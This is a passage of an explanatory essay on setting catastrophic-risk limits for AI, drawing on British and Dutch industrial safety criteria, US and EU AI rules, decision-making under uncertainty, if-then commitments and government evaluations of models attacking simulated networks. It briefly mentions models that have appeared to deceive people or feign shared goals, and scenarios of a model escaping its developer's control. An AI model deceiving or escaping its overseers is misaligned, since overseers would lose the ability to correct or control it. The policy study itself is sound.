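HSE took the figure from a decision about Canvey Island, in the Thames, where industrial installations posed a danger to the people living around them. After Parliament had discussed reports on the danger and some improvements had been made, ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the resulting criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. AI differs even more from those installations, so the figures below illustrate the method and are not a proposed standard.

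A single point doesn't show how strict the limit should be for larger accidents. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in a Dutch engineering textbook, gives the general rule:

chance per year of N or more deaths ≤ C / N^α

C sets the height of the line and α sets how steeply it falls. The permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths if α is 1, and to the square of that number if α is 2. Both lines in the table pass through HSE's point.

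| Deaths | Limit if α is 1 | Limit if α is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |

An accident that kills exactly 50 people once in 5,000 years causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year, and so does one that kills 5,000 people once in 500,000 years. Engineers call the shallower line risk neutral because it allows both accidents the same average. The steeper line allows the larger accident to cause an average of only 0.0001 deaths a year, so it gives much more weight to a death in a huge accident than to a death in a small one.

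### How steeply the limit should fall

The Netherlands uses the steeper rule for industrial sites, with C set at 1 in 1,000. At 50 deaths, the Dutch limit is 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than HSE's. Risktec's *Societal risk criteria*, a consultancy's guide, suggests that the Dutch rule is restrictive enough to raise doubts about its merits. According to TU Delft, though, Dutch authorities treat the limit as a reference in practice. They can accept a site above it, but they must justify accepting any site, even one below it.

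The usual reason for a steep line is that people react more strongly to one explosion that kills 1,000 people than to 1,000 car crashes that kill one person each. Nuclear engineers have long held a similar view, which Momal's *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* traces to an early safety specialist who built an aversion to large accidents into his well-known diagram. A panel of nuclear safety professionals tended to agree with him.

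A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences reached a similar result from statistics. It proposed judging a danger by its average yearly deaths plus three times their standard deviation, which measures how much the toll varies around the average. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 100 chance a year of killing one person, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100. Both cause 0.01 deaths a year on average, but the first scores about 0.31 on the committee's measure and the second about 3.0.

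Critics doubt that the public wants limits to tighten this way. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviewed studies of how people judge risks to society and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. It defined catastrophe aversion as preferring a narrower spread of losses when the average loss is the same. HSE also moved away from giving large accidents extra weight. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, advised inspectors of major chemical sites. In it, HSE noted that research had questioned such weighting, assumed the shallower line and preferred to compare sites by their expected deaths.

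Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that pass-or-fail lines of any slope can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent judgements. For example, a line through HSE's point with the shallower slope would reject both Design A, which has a 1 in 4,000 chance a year of killing 50 people, and Design B, which has a 1 in 400,000 chance a year of killing 5,000. But if the company tossed a coin to decide which one to build, the chance of each accident would halve, and the combined risk would pass. It is unreasonable to reject both designs but accept a random choice between them.

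Evans and Verlander would instead have regulators score how bad each outcome is and minimise the probability-weighted average, called expected disutility. A regulator could still count a death in a large accident as worse than a death in a small one, but would judge a plant by its average across all possible accidents rather than fail it for crossing the line at one point.

The evidence makes public feeling a weak basis for the steeper rule. A better argument is that an accident can do damage that isn't counted in its death toll. A city's hospitals can treat 50 casualties, but 5,000 might overwhelm them, and people with unrelated illnesses would then die too. Regulators who expect such effects should estimate them directly where they can, and use the steeper rule where they can't.

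### As low as reasonably practicable

A site that meets the limit may still have to reduce its risk further. HSE sorts risks into three regions. It normally rules out risks in the unacceptable region, whatever the benefits, and usually asks for little further action on risks in the broadly acceptable region. In the tolerable region between them, operators must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

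HSE's tolerable region for a member of the public runs from a 1 in a million to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. Britain's nuclear regulator uses the same two figures. These are limits on individual risk, the danger to one person, and a regulator needs them as well as limits on large accidents. TU Delft gives the example of a car whose technical faults have a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone each year. A thousand of these cars would kill one person a century, but 10 million would kill 100 people a year, even though each driver's risk stayed the same. A popular AI system could likewise be safe enough for each user but do a great deal of harm overall.

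Under the ALARP test, operators must adopt a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so they often have to pay more than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. For 2008, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million, so a £10 million precaution expected to save one life costs about six times its benefit. HSE's guidance mentions a suggested maximum cost-to-benefit ratio of 10 for risks near the unacceptable region and allows a lower one for smaller risks. The operator might therefore have to buy this precaution at a dangerous site but not at a fairly safe one.

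If g is the permitted ratio of cost to benefit, the earlier formula for the break-even probability becomes

p = c / (g × e × S)

With a ratio of 10, a precaution is required at a tenth of the probability that would otherwise justify it. But the ratio is hard to determine, because *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, from HSE, says the disproportion must always be gross but that HSE's guidelines don't define "gross". Critics also complain that ALARP is vague and can discourage innovation. Its advantage over a limit alone is that a company just below the limit still has to look for cheap ways to reduce the danger.

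### Sharing a limit between many sources

A society cares about the total danger from all its chemical plants, so a national limit has to be divided among them. In the Dutch flood committee's method, the frequency allowed at each site is inversely proportional to the number of independent sites. If the number of sites rises from 100 to 1,000, the frequency allowed at each falls to a tenth of what it was.

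AI has no obvious equivalent of a site. A regulator could apply the limit to each model, each company or the whole industry, and the choice would greatly change how much total risk the rule permits. If the rule let each new model add 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon, a hundred models could add one percentage point even if every company obeyed the rule.

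The Dutch method also assumes that sites fail independently. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warn in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that AI products that share an underlying model may fail together. If 100 products always did, the same national limit would allow each only a hundredth of the failure frequency that the method allows an independent site.

### Where AI rules draw the line

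AI rules often contain two thresholds, one for which models the rules cover and one for the harm itself. The first is usually based on the amount of computing used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. Training computation is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of danger, so it works best as a filter for deciding which models need a closer look. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to update the number and to replace the measure altogether.

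California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose such a risk, and they must follow it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't forbid releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

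New York's legislature originally passed a stronger rule. The 2025 text of the RAISE Act set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The governor signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act follows California's definition, which lowers the casualty threshold to about 50, but it drops the ban, so crossing the threshold has weaker consequences. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

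The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter has companies define their own risk levels, based on what a model can do, rather than setting a fixed number of deaths. Companies may add estimates of the risk itself. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words. A company that finds the risk unacceptable must act, if necessary by withholding or withdrawing the model. Unlike the American state laws, the AI Act lets a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, challenge the company's judgement.

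The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It has two capability levels. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could open up entirely new routes, and needs safeguards during development too. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders decide.

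Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, similarly gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of catastrophe. Its thresholds describe capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It now publishes reports on the risks of its models.

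| Rule | Severity threshold | Probability threshold | Who judges | If the line is crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | The company | It must follow its own published framework |
| RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | The company | As in California |
| EU Code | No fixed number | Set by the company | The company, with oversight by the AI Office | Stronger safeguards, or no release |
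| OpenAI (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No number | The company's leaders | Safeguards before release or during development |
| Anthropic (2026) | Defined through capabilities | No number | The company | Safeguards and published risk reports |

HSE's criterion and SB 53 both start at about 50 casualties, though HSE counts only deaths. HSE also set a limit on how often such an accident could be expected, which SB 53 does not. In Britain, operators of the largest chemical sites submitted safety reports, and HSE's inspectors decided whether the operators had shown that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable. Under SB 53, a company judges for itself whether the risk from its model is low enough.

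The American thresholds don't tighten as the possible harm grows, either. In California, a material risk of 60 deaths and an equally likely risk of 6 million deaths trigger the same duties. A court might decide that a larger disaster can be less likely and still count as a "material" risk, but the law doesn't specify a probability for either.

### Turning a risk limit into a capability threshold

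In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose using risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm, to help set capability thresholds.

Dutch flood engineers similarly turn a limit on each resident's risk of drowning into a limit on how often a dyke may fail. Suppose each resident behind a dyke should face at most a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of drowning, and a flood would kill about one in ten of them. The dyke may then fail at most once in 10,000 years. Engineers can design to that standard without recalculating the acceptable number of deaths at every inspection.

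For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies first choose an acceptable level of risk. The companies would then build a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to a disaster, and use it to find the capability level at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. Testers can check a new AI model against that capability level.

Suppose a regulator permits a 1 in 500,000 chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 5,000 people, and ten groups a year try to use an AI model for one. Each attempt may then have at most a 1 in 5 million chance of success. If safeguards stop 99% of attempts, the rest may succeed up to 1 time in 50,000. The capability threshold is the point at which the AI model would push their success rate above that limit. If 1,000 groups try instead, that limit falls to 1 in 5 million, and an AI model that was acceptable before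 may now be too dangerous. The risk model therefore has to include an estimate of the number of would-be attackers, which nobody can learn by testing the AI model.

Despite this weakness, the method could correct two faults in thresholds based only on capability. Companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause a disaster and pay less attention to how likely that is. Koessler and colleagues point out that this can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences. Thresholds for different dangers can also allow very different levels of risk. A company might accept a hundred times more expected deaths from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing, because it never expressed the two in the same units.

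Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies deciding whether to release a model use risk thresholds to inform the decision, alongside other considerations, but rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. For now this seems right, provided that companies publish the risk model. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a capability threshold came from a risk limit or a guess.

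### Numbers for severity, words for probability

Legislators can set a threshold for deaths by deciding what they consider a catastrophe. A probability limit is harder because someone has to show that a company has met it. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker using its model would succeed less than 1 time in 50,000, a company would need about 150,000 realistic trials without a single success. Nobody can run that many trials of a biological attack, so the company would have to rely on very imprecise expert estimates to show that it had met the legal limit.

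A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. If a model is illegal at a 1 in 1,000 risk but legal at 1 in 1,100, a company's analysts will be under pressure to find reasons for the lower figure. Regulators of chemical sites face the same problem, but they can compare an operator's estimates with records of leaks, fires and equipment failures at other plants.

Kolt and colleagues give another reason to set limits in words rather than numbers. They favour open-ended standards because regulators may need to act on incomplete evidence, such as early test results that show a dangerous capability. They argue that in a system where one failure can set off others, the harm from waiting may multiply, while the burden of an extra safeguard only adds up. A regulator who first had to prove that the risk exceeded 1 in 5,000 might act too late. Their argument is strongest when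 the danger spreads fast and the safeguard imposes little burden, and weaker for a long ban, whose burdens could also build up year after year.

One argument against stating limits in words is that companies can interpret the same words very differently. One company might call a 10% chance of killing 50 people "material" and ignore a 1% chance, while another might take a 1 in 10,000 chance seriously. The highest number of expected deaths each would accept differs by a factor of up to 1,000, yet both could claim to follow the law. Once companies have spent billions of dollars on a model, they also have a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a numerical limit in advance makes this harder.

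Legislators may also prefer a word like "material" because it lets them avoid defending the risk they allow. A government that permits a 1 in 5,000 chance of 50 deaths has to justify that choice to the people who might die. HSE published its number anyway, and described it as a guideline to apply with common sense. AI regulators could also start with a guideline, giving a broad range rather than a single limit, or could require each company to publish the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept. Koessler and colleagues want companies to begin experimenting with such thresholds, but think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to set them, since most of those at risk have no say in what a company decides.

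## Choosing a policy when probabilities cannot be agreed

A limit on catastrophic risk is useful only if someone can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the limit. Experts often cannot do this for AI, but policymakers still have to choose a policy. Planners facing similar problems with water supplies and climate change have developed ways to compare policies without first agreeing how likely each future is.

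### Testing policies against many futures

Analysts usually make a best estimate of the future and recommend the policy that does best in it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) say in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that this works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, people may argue about the forecast instead of the policy, or choose a policy that fails because the forecast was wrong.

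Robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed at RAND, starts from the policies instead:

1. Officials and other people with a stake in the decision list the policies they could adopt, the facts they are unsure about and the results they care about.
2. Analysts build a computer model that works out the result of each policy under a given set of assumptions. They run it hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions.
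3. They search the results for the conditions in which each policy fails.
4. They revise the policies to cope with those conditions, or decide that the extra protection costs too much, and then repeat the process.

A policy is robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, including when judged by people with different values. It need not be the best policy in any one future.

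In 2005, a water agency in Southern California adopted a 25-year plan that did not account for climate change. RAND later tested the plan under 200 sets of assumptions. In about 120 of them, it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. These cases came mostly from three conditions occurring together: less rain, less of that rain reaching underground reserves, and a larger-than-expected effect of climate change on imported water. The agency could prepare for that combination without agreeing on how likely it was. RAND found that if the agency kept the same early investments but compared supply with demand every five years, and acted when the gap grew too large, the number of expensive cases fell to about 30.

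The method can also show that a result depends on one assumption. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against losses from very large terrorist attacks. Two government agencies had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any other level of compensation.

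Both accounts come from RAND, and the improvement in the water plan was calculated with a model, not observed over 25 years. AI policy also lacks a model as good as the ones engineers have for rivers and reservoirs. Lempert and colleagues reply that a model can be useful without predicting anything, as long as it shows what follows from each set of assumptions. But if the model leaves out a way that AI could cause harm, running it more times won't reveal the omission.

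### Three policies and two futures

An example with invented costs shows how the choice works. AI does little damage in the mild future whatever the rules, but it can do a great deal in the severe future. Staged rules start light and become strict after a warning sign, so some harm happens before they take full effect. The costs, in billions of dollars, include the burden of the rules and any harm from AI.

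| Policy | Mild future | Severe future |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 10 | 20 |
| Staged rules | 4 | 50 |
| Light rules | 0 | 200 |

If p is the chance of the severe future, the expected costs are:

- strict rules: 10 + 10p
- staged rules: 4 + 46p
- light rules: 200p

Light rules have the lowest expected cost when p is below about 2.6%, staged rules when it is between 2.6% and about 16.7%, and strict rules when it is higher.

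These break-even points show whether a disagreement about probability matters. Two officials who put the chance of the severe future at 20% and 60% should both choose strict rules. If their estimates were 1% and 5%, the gap would be much smaller, but one should choose light rules and the other staged rules. Lempert and colleagues recommend using probabilities this way, asking what people would have to believe to prefer one policy to another. For AI, though, credible estimates may be so far apart that they support all three policies.

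### Regret and cost limits

Minimax regret is a rule that needs no probabilities. The regret of a policy in a given future is the difference between its cost and the cost of the best policy for that future:

regret = cost of the policy − lowest cost available in that future

A policymaker who follows the rule finds each policy's largest regret and chooses the policy for which that figure is smallest.

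| Policy | Regret in the mild future | Regret in the severe future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Staged rules | 4 | 30 | 30 |
| Light rules | 0 | 180 | 180 |

Minimax regret selects strict rules. Maximin would too, because the worst cost of strict rules is 20, compared with 200 for light rules. But the two methods can select different policies. If light rules cost 25 in the severe future instead of 200, maximin would still select strict rules, since 20 is less than 25. Minimax regret would select light rules, because their largest regret would be 5, compared with 10 for strict rules.

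Like maximin, minimax regret ignores probability even when people know something about it, so it would still select strict rules if the severe future had a one-in-a-million chance. The statistician L. J. Savage, whose work Lempert and colleagues draw on, recognised that the rule could be too sensitive to unlikely disasters and that it can be undemocratic, because a view held by one person counts as much as a view held by thousands.

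Policymakers can instead set the highest cost they would accept in any future. A cap of 60 would exclude light rules but allow strict or staged rules, and officials could choose between those two on other grounds, such as which one the legislature would pass. A cap of 40 would allow only strict rules, and a cap of 15 would allow none of the three. This method replaces a judgement about probability with one about how much loss a society can bear, which elected politicians may be better placed to make.

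### How probability comes back in

People who leave out probabilities still have to decide which futures to include. Suppose a critic of strict rules adds a third future, in which AI is safe and medically valuable, and strict rules delay the benefits. The costs in that future are 100 for strict rules, 10 for staged rules and 0 for light rules. The largest regret for strict rules rises to 100, so minimax regret now selects staged rules, which are also the only policy under the cap of 60. If a supporter of strict rules answers that the third future is too far-fetched to include, they are making a claim about its probability.

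Lempert and colleagues accept that analysts need such judgements. In their 2003 book, they allow analysts to exclude futures that break the laws of physics, but also to rely on intuitions, such as the belief that economic growth is unlikely to average more than 4% a year over the whole century. They recommend including doubtful futures at first, then looking closely at the ones that change the result. Analysts can then introduce probabilities once only a few uncertainties still matter.

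This is a good reply, but people still have to use judgement. It gives them a narrower question to argue about, such as whether strict rules could delay medicines that much. Readers also have to avoid treating a count of futures as a probability. The revised water plan was expensive in about 30 of 200 futures, but that doesn't mean it had a 15% chance of being expensive.

Another objection is that robust policies can cost more than policies chosen to fit the actual probability. If the chance of the severe future is 1%, light rules have an expected cost of $2 billion, staged rules about $4.5 billion and strict rules about $10.1 billion. A government that chose strict rules because it didn't know the probability would pay about $8 billion more on average than one that knew it and chose light rules.

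One option is to build a limit on costs into the policy. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) describe a "safety valve" for climate policy, which would ensure that emissions fall without the reductions becoming too expensive. In their 2003 analysis of sustainable development, they rejected several simpler policies before arriving at one of this kind. It set ten-year environmental goals and adjusted the measures every year, subject to a cost limit. It did well in a wide range of futures under all four of the ways they valued the results.

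A safety valve is riskier for AI. Safeguards may become expensive because the systems have become more dangerous, and a cost limit would then release companies from the rules when the rules mattered most.

### If-then commitments

Staged rules need a warning sign for when to tighten them. AI policy usually provides one through an if-then commitment, a promise to take a specified precaution once a specified capability appears or event occurs. Several company policies now in force work partly this way.

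*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an example in which the trigger is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer could then release the model only in a form that reliably withheld such advice, even from a determined user. It would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, so that terrorists were highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that couldn't do both would have to stop releasing or even storing the model, and would probably have to pause development as it approached the trigger.

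Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, thinks such commitments can appeal to people who disagree about timing. Those who think the dangerous capability will arrive soon would expect safeguards soon, while those who think it may never arrive would expect to pay for little more than testing. Both groups still have to agree that the capability would be dangerous enough to justify the precaution. Karnofsky acknowledges that whether a commitment is wise depends on the details of the risk.

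An if-then commitment requires a trigger that people can measure. In Karnofsky's ideal experiment, people without relevant expertise would try to make and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Nobody can safely run that experiment, so testers might have people attempt similar laboratory tasks with a pathogen that cannot spread among humans. Such studies are slow and expensive. When Karnofsky wrote, most testers instead used easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does well on these may still be unable to replace an expert adviser. One that does badly probably can't, although different prompts or extra tools might improve its results.

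There also has to be enough time between the trigger and the harm. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that precautions begin when tests show a dangerous capability is near. If safeguards take nine months to build and the capability is six months away, a company that starts building them at the warning sign will still have to delay its model by three months. Kolt and colleagues compare the problem to a pandemic, in which lockdowns and border closures work best before the disease has spread widely, when evidence about it is still limited.

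Finally, someone has to be able to enforce the response. Karnofsky sees voluntary commitments partly as a way to try out rules that regulators could later impose. Until regulators impose them, companies keep judging their own models.

### Missed and rewritten triggers

The three-policy example assumed that the warning sign always works. Suppose instead that testers sometimes miss it in the severe future, and society then bears the full $200 billion of harm plus the $4 billion cost of the staged rules. The table shows when staged rules would still have the lowest expected cost.

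| Chance of missing the trigger | Chance of the severe future at which staged rules are cheapest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% to 16.7% |
| 10% | 2.9% to 11.7% |
| 50% | 5.2% to 5.3% |

If testers miss the trigger half the time, there is almost no cost-based case for staged rules. A more sensitive trigger would reduce misses but produce more false alarms, which can damage trust in the system and create pressure to relax it.

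Using several kinds of trigger could help. Transformer, an AI news outlet, describes researchers' proposal for a blueprint that would match policy responses to demonstrated harms as well as capabilities. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, similarly suggests that public bodies tighten controls automatically when they see certain capabilities, patterns of incidents or signs of misuse. Nobody has tested Xavier's framework in practice. Incident-based triggers are also of little use against a disaster that comes without smaller incidents first.

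Companies can also rewrite their triggers. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, which shows how easily a company can change a commitment it made to itself. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that someone writing a commitment in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI systems appeared to deceive people or pretended to share human goals. Models have since done such things, or come close, and companies have continued development. The post proposes that companies now honour the commitments they would have made in 2020.

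This argument relies on hindsight, because its author chose the triggers after seeing what had happened. A person in 2020 might have set a much higher bar than the appearance of deception. But the post illustrates how people can get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. A written trigger at least makes it obvious when someone moves it, especially if changing it requires a regulator's approval. Governments have been vague about triggers too. Kolt and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act lets officials change its list of high-risk uses, but it is unclear what evidence would lead them to do so.

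### Who acts when a trigger is reached

A company's if-then commitment covers only what that company will do. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that responding to a serious failure would also require action by regulators, cloud providers and operators of critical infrastructure, who may not know one another's plans. He gives the example of a model that escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself. It would still be running somewhere, but it might not be dangerous enough to trigger anyone's emergency plan.

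Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish scenarios, and companies and agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps, such as an AI company relying on a cloud provider to shut down a model while the provider planned to wait for a court order. Companies might also have to put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

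He supports the idea with experiments on climate cooperation, in which people contributed much less towards preventing a catastrophe when they didn't know where the danger threshold lay. A registry would help people predict one another's responses but not locate the threshold, so it would address only part of the problem in the experiments.

Companies could file impressive plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and officials could mistake the paperwork for readiness. Mengesha accepts both dangers but argues that an imperfect system introduced soon is better than a perfect one introduced later, because institutions need practice. His reply depends on the regular exercises he recommends, which can reveal problems that a written plan could easily hide, such as a company having nobody on duty who is authorised to shut down a model.

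### Planning around what governments can do

Governments also have to prepare their own responses. Defence and emergency planners often use capability-based planning, working out what a government must be able to do across many possible crises. "Capability" here means the government's abilities, not an AI system's.

Mengesha and colleagues proposed a version for AI in August 2026. They listed 65 government abilities, such as cutting off access to a dangerous model, to be rated against scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each scenario, raters judge whether an ability would help, whether the government could use it without special preparation and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and the harm it might do. Officials can then apply different decision rules to the same ratings. For example,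 they can favour abilities that help in many scenarios without doing severe harm, or consider only the worst scenarios.

In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 abilities. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If that result held up, a government could start on both before agreeing how much risk to accept. The main exception was a rule that counted only abilities that could decisively change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, containing a model already in use ranked first and mobilising institutions ranked close to the bottom. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities, with no substitute for any of them, so lacking one could make the response fail.

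These findings are very tentative. The researchers did the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings for each ability in a scenario, and they say they are not firmly committed to the ranking. Their most practical suggestion depends little on the ratings: governments should decide in advance which institution would lead the response to each type of crisis, which would cost little.

The choice of scenarios can also bias the results. The researchers weighted every scenario equally to avoid predicting which was most likely, but they admit that this implicitly gives more weight to the kinds of future that appear most often in the set. They cite an American planning exercise in which 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat. Their own set fits a world of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress, and when several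 scenarios fitted the same description, they favoured the more severe. They argue that some bias may be unavoidable and that it is better to state the selection rules so that others can challenge them.

Their method also doesn't specify when a government should start building each ability, so officials would still need triggers.

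## Whether more capable AI makes failures more severe

Weighing a governance failure requires an estimate of the harm it would do, and the case for strict precaution assumes that this harm increases as AI becomes more capable. Evidence on this assumption concerns either potential severity, which is the harm a system could do if its safeguards failed or somebody removed them, or realised severity, which is the harm that failures have actually done. For example, a model that can break into hospital networks but never leaves its developer's servers has high potential severity but no realised severity.

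Most of the measurements concern potential severity. Many also measure how often an attack would succeed, which belongs to P in the expected-loss formula, and provide little information about S, the damage a successful attack would do.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The clearest recent gains are in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how far they get in attacking simulated company networks without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours to complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model.

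A month later, a newer version of the same model did better and finished a second network that no earlier model had finished, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By December, AISI had built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

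| Simulated network | Model | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (better secured) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
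| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy result should be discounted somewhat. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error started the models further inside the network than intended. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, said the test didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

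None of these figures measures damage. The Last Ones was the same network in every attempt, so going from 3 successes in 10 to 6 in 10 doubles the chance that an attack works without changing what the attacker gains from it. More capable AI could make failures more severe by letting attackers target more networks at once. Mathur gives a median cost of $168 for each successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra, so $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 successful runs. A criminal group with a few skilled hackers can work on only a few networks at once, but a group with a copy of such a model could attack thousands in the same week. A single campaign could then do far more harm than any one break-in if real networks were about as easy to attack as the simulated one, which nobody has shown.

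The institute also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. At the faster rate, task length grows nearly sixfold in a year. Damage might grow sixfold too, or by a factor of only about 2.4 if it rises with the square root of task length. It might hardly grow at all if the worst attacks are limited by something other than skill, such as how many companies run the same faulty software. The trend isn't enough to determine which of these is right, because longer tasks aren't necessarily more harmful. The test also has little room to measure further improvement, since the newest models complete almost all of its longest tasks and only six tasks take an expert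 eight hours or more.

### The chance of a large epidemic

Nobody can simulate a biological attack all the way to the harm, so researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

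The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The median forecast rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems in a written test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise an influenza virus. The influenza forecast fell to 0.4% when experts assumed that developers kept the most advanced models closed and protected them against users who try to trick them, and that the law required companies selling synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Those safeguards would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. The experts didn't give a comparable figure for the virology test scenario.

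These forecasts estimate the chance of an epidemic that exceeds a fixed death toll. Each is a single point on an FN-curve, so an epidemic that killed 150,000 people would count the same as one that killed 150 million. If every such epidemic killed 200,000 people, raising the yearly chance from 0.3% to 1.5% would raise expected deaths from 600 to 3,000 a year. If AI also made each epidemic ten times deadlier, expected deaths would rise to 30,000 a year. The published forecasts are consistent with both cases. Asking the same experts about thresholds of one million and ten million deaths would help distinguish them, because a rise of much more than fivefold at the higher thresholds would mean that the experts expected worse epidemics as well as more frequent ones.

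*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to estimate how many deaths more capable AI would cause. In its central scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which the report equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. If AI doesn't change how deadly each epidemic is, those numbers imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. (An abstract of the report gives lower probabilities, 0.1% and 0.6%, and about 10,000 deaths.) The increase comes from more frequent attacks. The report finds higher damages where AI also helps people discover new viruses, and in that case severity itself could depend on capability.

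### A laboratory trial with novices

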